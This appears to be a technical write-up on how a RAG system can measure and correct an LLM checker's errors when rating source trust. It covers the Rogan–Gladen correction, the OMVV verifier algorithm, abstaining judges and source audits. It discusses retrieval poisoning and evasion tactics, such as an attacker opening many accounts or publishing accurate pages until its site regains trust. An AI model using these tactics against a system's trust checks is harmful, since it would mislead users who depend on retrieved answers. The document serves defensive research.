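Some labels affect many more documents than others, so an operator who can recheck only a few should start with the most influential. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (Franci, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) estimates a label's influence from its share of the edge weights around each unlabelled item. In the paper's experiments, correcting one third of the wrong labels, chosen by influence, halved the harm. In TrustPropRAG, the only label on a large site would be a good one to recheck, since it can determine the trust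 of every page there.

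## Measuring and correcting the checker's errors

Auditing an answer means comparing the checker's verdict with a trusted one, usually a person's. A single audit can correct only that answer's label, but enough audits let the operator estimate the checker's false-alarm rate f and miss rate m, and use these estimates to correct every source's record.

### Solving for the true error rate

A source's share of bad verdicts is r = f + (1 − m − f)u, where u is the share of its answers that are really wrong. Solving for u gives

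$$\hat u = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}.$$

With f = 0.10 and m = 0.20, the honest source's 0.135 becomes 0.035/0.7 = 0.05, and the poisoning source's 0.52 becomes 0.60. Both are the true values. (These figures, and later ones about imaginary sources, are illustrative calculations that do not appear in the papers named beside them.)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen described it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for medical screening, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They simulated a judge with f = 0.10 and m = 0.30, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 audited answers. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based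 on the raw verdicts almost never did.

The correction removes bias but increases random variation. With 100 verdicts, the standard error of the honest source's r is 0.034, and dividing by 0.7 raises it to 0.049. The source's estimated error rate would be below zero about 12% of the time.

Those figures assume that the operator knows f and m exactly. Lee and colleagues also account for the uncertainty from the audits. In the notation used here, with n verdicts, n_c audited correct answers and n_w audited wrong ones, the standard error is

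$$\frac{1}{1-m-f}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-u)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_c}+u^2\,\frac{m(1-m)}{n_w}}.$$

Estimating an f of 0.10 to within 0.03 at 95% confidence takes about 384 audited correct answers. An error of 0.03 in f would still move the honest source's estimate from 0.05 to roughly 0.01 or 0.09. Estimating an m of 0.20 to the same precision takes about 683 wrong answers, and if only 5% of answers are wrong, an operator would have to audit nearly 14,000 answers to find them. An error in m matters little for a source that is rarely wrong, because the formula multiplies the term for m by u². If m were really 0.30, the honest source's estimate would be 0.043 instead of 0.05.

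With 384 correct and 20 wrong answers audited, the standard error for the honest source can't fall below 0.022, however many verdicts the checker produces. The operator could get the same precision by auditing about 100 of the source's own answers and ignoring the checker. The correction therefore saves work only if the same audits can be used for at least five such sources. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. With the same number of human labels, the labels alone gave a more precise estimate than correcting any of the judges. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the correction was more precise.

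### When the error rates don't fit the source

Sharing audits between sources works only if the checker has the same error rates on all of them. If f is really 0.15 for the honest source but the operator assumes 0.10, r is 0.1825 and the source's estimated error rate is 0.118, more than twice the true rate of 0.05.

The correction slightly worsens the estimated error rate for the news source whose correct answers the judge rejects 40% of the time. If the source supplies 1% of all correct answers, a random sample of 384 would include about four from it, too few to change f noticeably. The judge marks 42% of the source's answers as bad, and the correction would raise this to an estimated error rate of 45%.

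Published corrections have gone wrong in similar ways. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), error rates measured on a whole test set didn't fit its easier subsets, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. Too few audits can also produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates on one dataset fell below zero when one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels. Some researchers set negative results to zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), but this doesn't fix the error that caused them. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no correction could recover them from the judge's output.

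*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides the closest measured analogue to comparing two sources. It compares two language models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Its Youden's index (1 − m − f) was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

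| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction strengthened the wrong conclusion, and using separate error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from a model's accuracy on its own audited answers and uses the judge's other verdicts only to adjust that figure, by an amount that shrinks towards zero if the judge is poor. Here PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

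### Choosing a checker and buying trusted labels

An operator can also reduce the checker's errors before they enter the ledger of source trust. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) proposes Online Multi-Verifier Verification (OMVV), an algorithm that chooses which cheap verifier to use for each answer and whether to pay for a trusted label. OMVV controls verdicts on answers and does not learn which sources to trust, so a trust system could use it in place of the checker but would still need the ledger.

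OMVV handles each answer as follows.

1. It picks one verifier at random, with probabilities proportional to the verifiers' weights.
2. The verifier scores the answer from 0 to 1. OMVV combines this score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree, which gives a combined score s.
3. It accepts the answer if s is above an upper threshold and rejects it if s is at or below a lower one. In between, it buys a trusted label from an "oracle" and follows that.
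4. It also buys labels for a small random share of the answers that it accepts or rejects outright.
5. It uses any label it bought to update that verifier's thresholds, then updates the weights of all the verifiers.

The random labels in step 4 come from an earlier method for a single verifier, described in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026). Without random labels, a verifier that confidently accepted almost everything would never receive the labels that could expose its mistakes.

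#### How the thresholds move

Suppose the operator wants OMVV to accept at most 20% of wrong answers. Each time a label reveals a wrong answer, the upper threshold rises by 0.8 of a step if the answer was above it and falls by 0.2 of a step otherwise. These moves balance when one wrong answer in five is above the threshold. The lower threshold follows the same logic for correct answers.

OMVV divides each move by q, the probability of obtaining the label. If it checks 5% of the answers it accepts, each wrong answer it finds counts 20 times, to make up for those it didn't check.

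#### How the weights move

The weights follow a method called Hedge, which lowers each option's weight exponentially according to its loss. For verifier k, the loss on one answer is

$$\ell(k)=\lambda\,(s_k-g)^2+(1-\lambda)\,c_k.$$

Here g is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, c_k is the cost of running the verifier, and λ sets how much accuracy counts against cost. OMVV always knows the cost, but it can compute the accuracy term only for the verifier it used, and only when it bought a label. It therefore estimates the loss by

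$$\hat\ell(k)=\lambda\,(s_k-g)^2\,\frac{I_k}{\bar w_k\,q}+(1-\lambda)\,c_k,$$

where I_k is 1 if OMVV used verifier k and bought a label, and 0 otherwise. The probability of using k is w̄_k, its share of the total weight. The new weight is the old one multiplied by exp(−η ℓ̂(k)), with a learning rate η.

For example, suppose λ is 0.5 and two verifiers have equal weights but different costs, 0.10 and 0.20. OMVV uses the lower-cost verifier, which gives a wrong answer a score of 0.9. OMVV accepts the answer, but a random check, which happens with probability 0.1, reveals the mistake.

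- The accuracy term of the cheaper verifier's true loss is 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405.
- The chance of using this verifier and buying the label was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the estimate contains 0.405/0.05 = 8.1. Adding 0.05 for cost gives 8.15.
- The other verifier's estimate contains only its cost, 0.10.
- With η = 0.05, the cheaper verifier's weight falls by about a third and the other's by 0.5%. The probability of using the cheaper one next time drops from 50% to 40%.

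The estimate of 8.15 is far above the true loss of 0.455, but such estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. The accuracy term is 8.1 in 5% of such cases and zero in the other 95%, which averages to 0.405. However, a single rare check can change the weights a lot.

The loss includes the cost of running a verifier but not the cost of the oracle labels that OMVV requests when that verifier's result is uncertain. OMVV can therefore give more weight to a verifier that is cheap to run but often sends answers to the oracle.

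#### What it guarantees

Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, the rates of false accepts and false rejects exceed the operator's targets by at most a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate. They make no assumptions about the questions or the verifiers. They also prove that, after T answers, the expected total loss exceeds the best single verifier's by at most an amount proportional to √T, so the average excess per answer approaches zero.

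The margin can be large. For one verifier, with a threshold step of 0.05, a minimum checking probability of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.35 after 1,000 wrong answers. A target of 20% then guarantees only that OMVV accepts less than 55% of those answers. After 100,000 wrong answers, the margin falls to 0.03.

#### What the experiments found

The experiments used 200 to 600 problems from each of four datasets, covering mathematics, logic puzzles and trivia. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem, and two small Qwen models served as verifiers. On every dataset, OMVV solved more problems at a lower total cost than Kiyani and colleagues' method did with either verifier alone. OMVV obtained labels for 15% to 25% of the answers and kept both error rates below the 20% target. The single-verifier method has a similar guarantee, but it accepted 77% of wrong answers in one case, which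 confirms that the guarantee provides little assurance for short runs.

Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the improvement jointly to the choice of verifiers, the combined scores and the selective use of the oracle. They did not test OMVV without the agreement signal, so it is unclear how much the choice of verifiers contributed. The signal may also be misleading in a poisoned retrieval system, because five answers written from the same planted passages would probably agree.

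The results for honest sources are less encouraging than the overall gain suggests. The next table uses the rates from TriviaQA, the task closest to a retrieval system's, and adds the bad verdicts that the two imaginary sources would receive.

| Method | f | m | Bad verdicts, honest source | Bad verdicts, poisoning source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B alone | 0.041 | 0.403 | 7% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 0.175 | 0.325 | 20% | 47% |
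| OMVV | 0.199 | 0.199 | 23% | 56% |

OMVV separates the two sources slightly better, but it gives the honest source three times as many bad verdicts as the smallest verifier does. That would exceed the 11.5% limit in Kumar and Sahaym's ledger. To prevent false distrust, an operator should set a much lower target for false rejects than for false accepts, which would probably require more labels. The oracle on TriviaQA was also a language model, GPT-4o, so these rates include any mistakes it made.

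### Abstaining when the judge is unsure

OMVV obtains a label when a verifier is uncertain. Another option, which needs no label, is to give no verdict and leave trust unchanged. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested a judge that first assesses an answer from memory. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again with the top three results. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. They set the two uncertainty thresholds on answers with known labels, so that the share of verdicts that are wrong should stay below a chosen limit.

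The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. It also stayed within the limit when the web searches were repeated about three months later on two of the datasets, although many of the retrieved pages had changed. But the judges gave few verdicts under a strict limit. At 5%, no judge gave a verdict on more than 21% of answers, and in many cases the judges gave almost none. At 20%, one judge gave verdicts on 82% of answers to Natural Questions with web search and 7% without it.

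Most "bad" verdicts can be false alarms even when the checker's overall error rate is low, as in the running example. For a trust system, it would make more sense to limit the share of "bad" verdicts that are false alarms, separately from errors among "good" verdicts, than to limit the overall error rate.

Abstention also depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. The entailment check in the LightRAG thesis did not meet this condition under attack. Web search could have the same problem if the results include the attacker's pages.

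### Auditing before blocking a source

A more targeted proposal is to use the checker's verdicts to identify sources to consider blocking, but require a person to check some of the rejected answers first. In the running example, 70% of the honest source's rejected answers are actually correct, compared with 8% of the poisoning source's. Suppose a person checks ten rejected answers from a source and blocks it only if at most three are correct. This rule would block the honest source about 1% of the time and fail to block the poisoning source about 0.5% of the time. It would almost never block the news source, because 90% of that source's rejected answers are correct.

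Ten audits for each nominated source take little work, unless an attacker opens thousands of accounts. But if the reviewer checked only whether the answers were wrong, the same rule would block an honest source that the system often retrieves beside poisoned documents 93% of the time, because most of that source's rejected answers really are wrong. The reviewer should therefore also check the documents, and count an answer against a source only if that source's own document supplied the false claim.

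### Auditing source by source

To measure f, an operator has to check accepted answers as well as rejected ones, because f also depends on how many correct answers the judge accepted. An operator could find sources whose correct answers the judge rejects too often by auditing a random sample of answers from each source. Twenty correct answers per source are enough for a first look. Investigating each source that had at least five of the twenty rejected would catch a source with an f of 0.40 about 95% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time for one with an f of 0.10.

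The guarantees from OMVV and from Kiyani and colleagues would not replace these audits. Kiyani and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only on average over all rounds, so a judge could meet its target overall while rejecting 40% of a small source's correct answers.

Auditing time grows with the number of sources. At five minutes per answer, auditing 20 answers from each of 1,000 sources would take almost 1,700 hours. An operator could group similar sources, such as news sites or specialist journals, and audit each group, but this would miss a problem that affects only one source in a group.

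PPI++ could combine a source's own audits with the judge's remaining verdicts, but the saving in audits would be small for sources that are rarely wrong. It would be about 20% for the honest source in the running example and about 3% for the news source.

### Testing distrusted sources

A system that has stopped using a source has no recent answers from it to audit. The system could still retrieve distrusted sources for a small random share of the questions they match, much as Kiyani and colleagues check verifiers at random.

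Suppose a distrusted site matches 100 questions a month, and the system tests it on 20 of them. Collecting the 53 good labels in a row that the ledger needs for a full recovery would take almost three months. Counting each test label five times, as OMVV does with its random checks, would reduce the wait to about two weeks, but each false alarm would also count five times.

The main drawback of these tests is exposure to poison. If the site is the poisoning source and the test answers go to users, about 12 of the 20 would be wrong. The system could instead generate the test answers without showing them to anyone, which would require 20 extra answers and verdicts a month for each distrusted site. Trusted labels would be preferable here, because if a systematic error by the judge caused the distrust, the judge would probably repeat it in the tests. An attacker could also publish accurate pages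 until its site recovered, so a site that passes should probably regain influence gradually.
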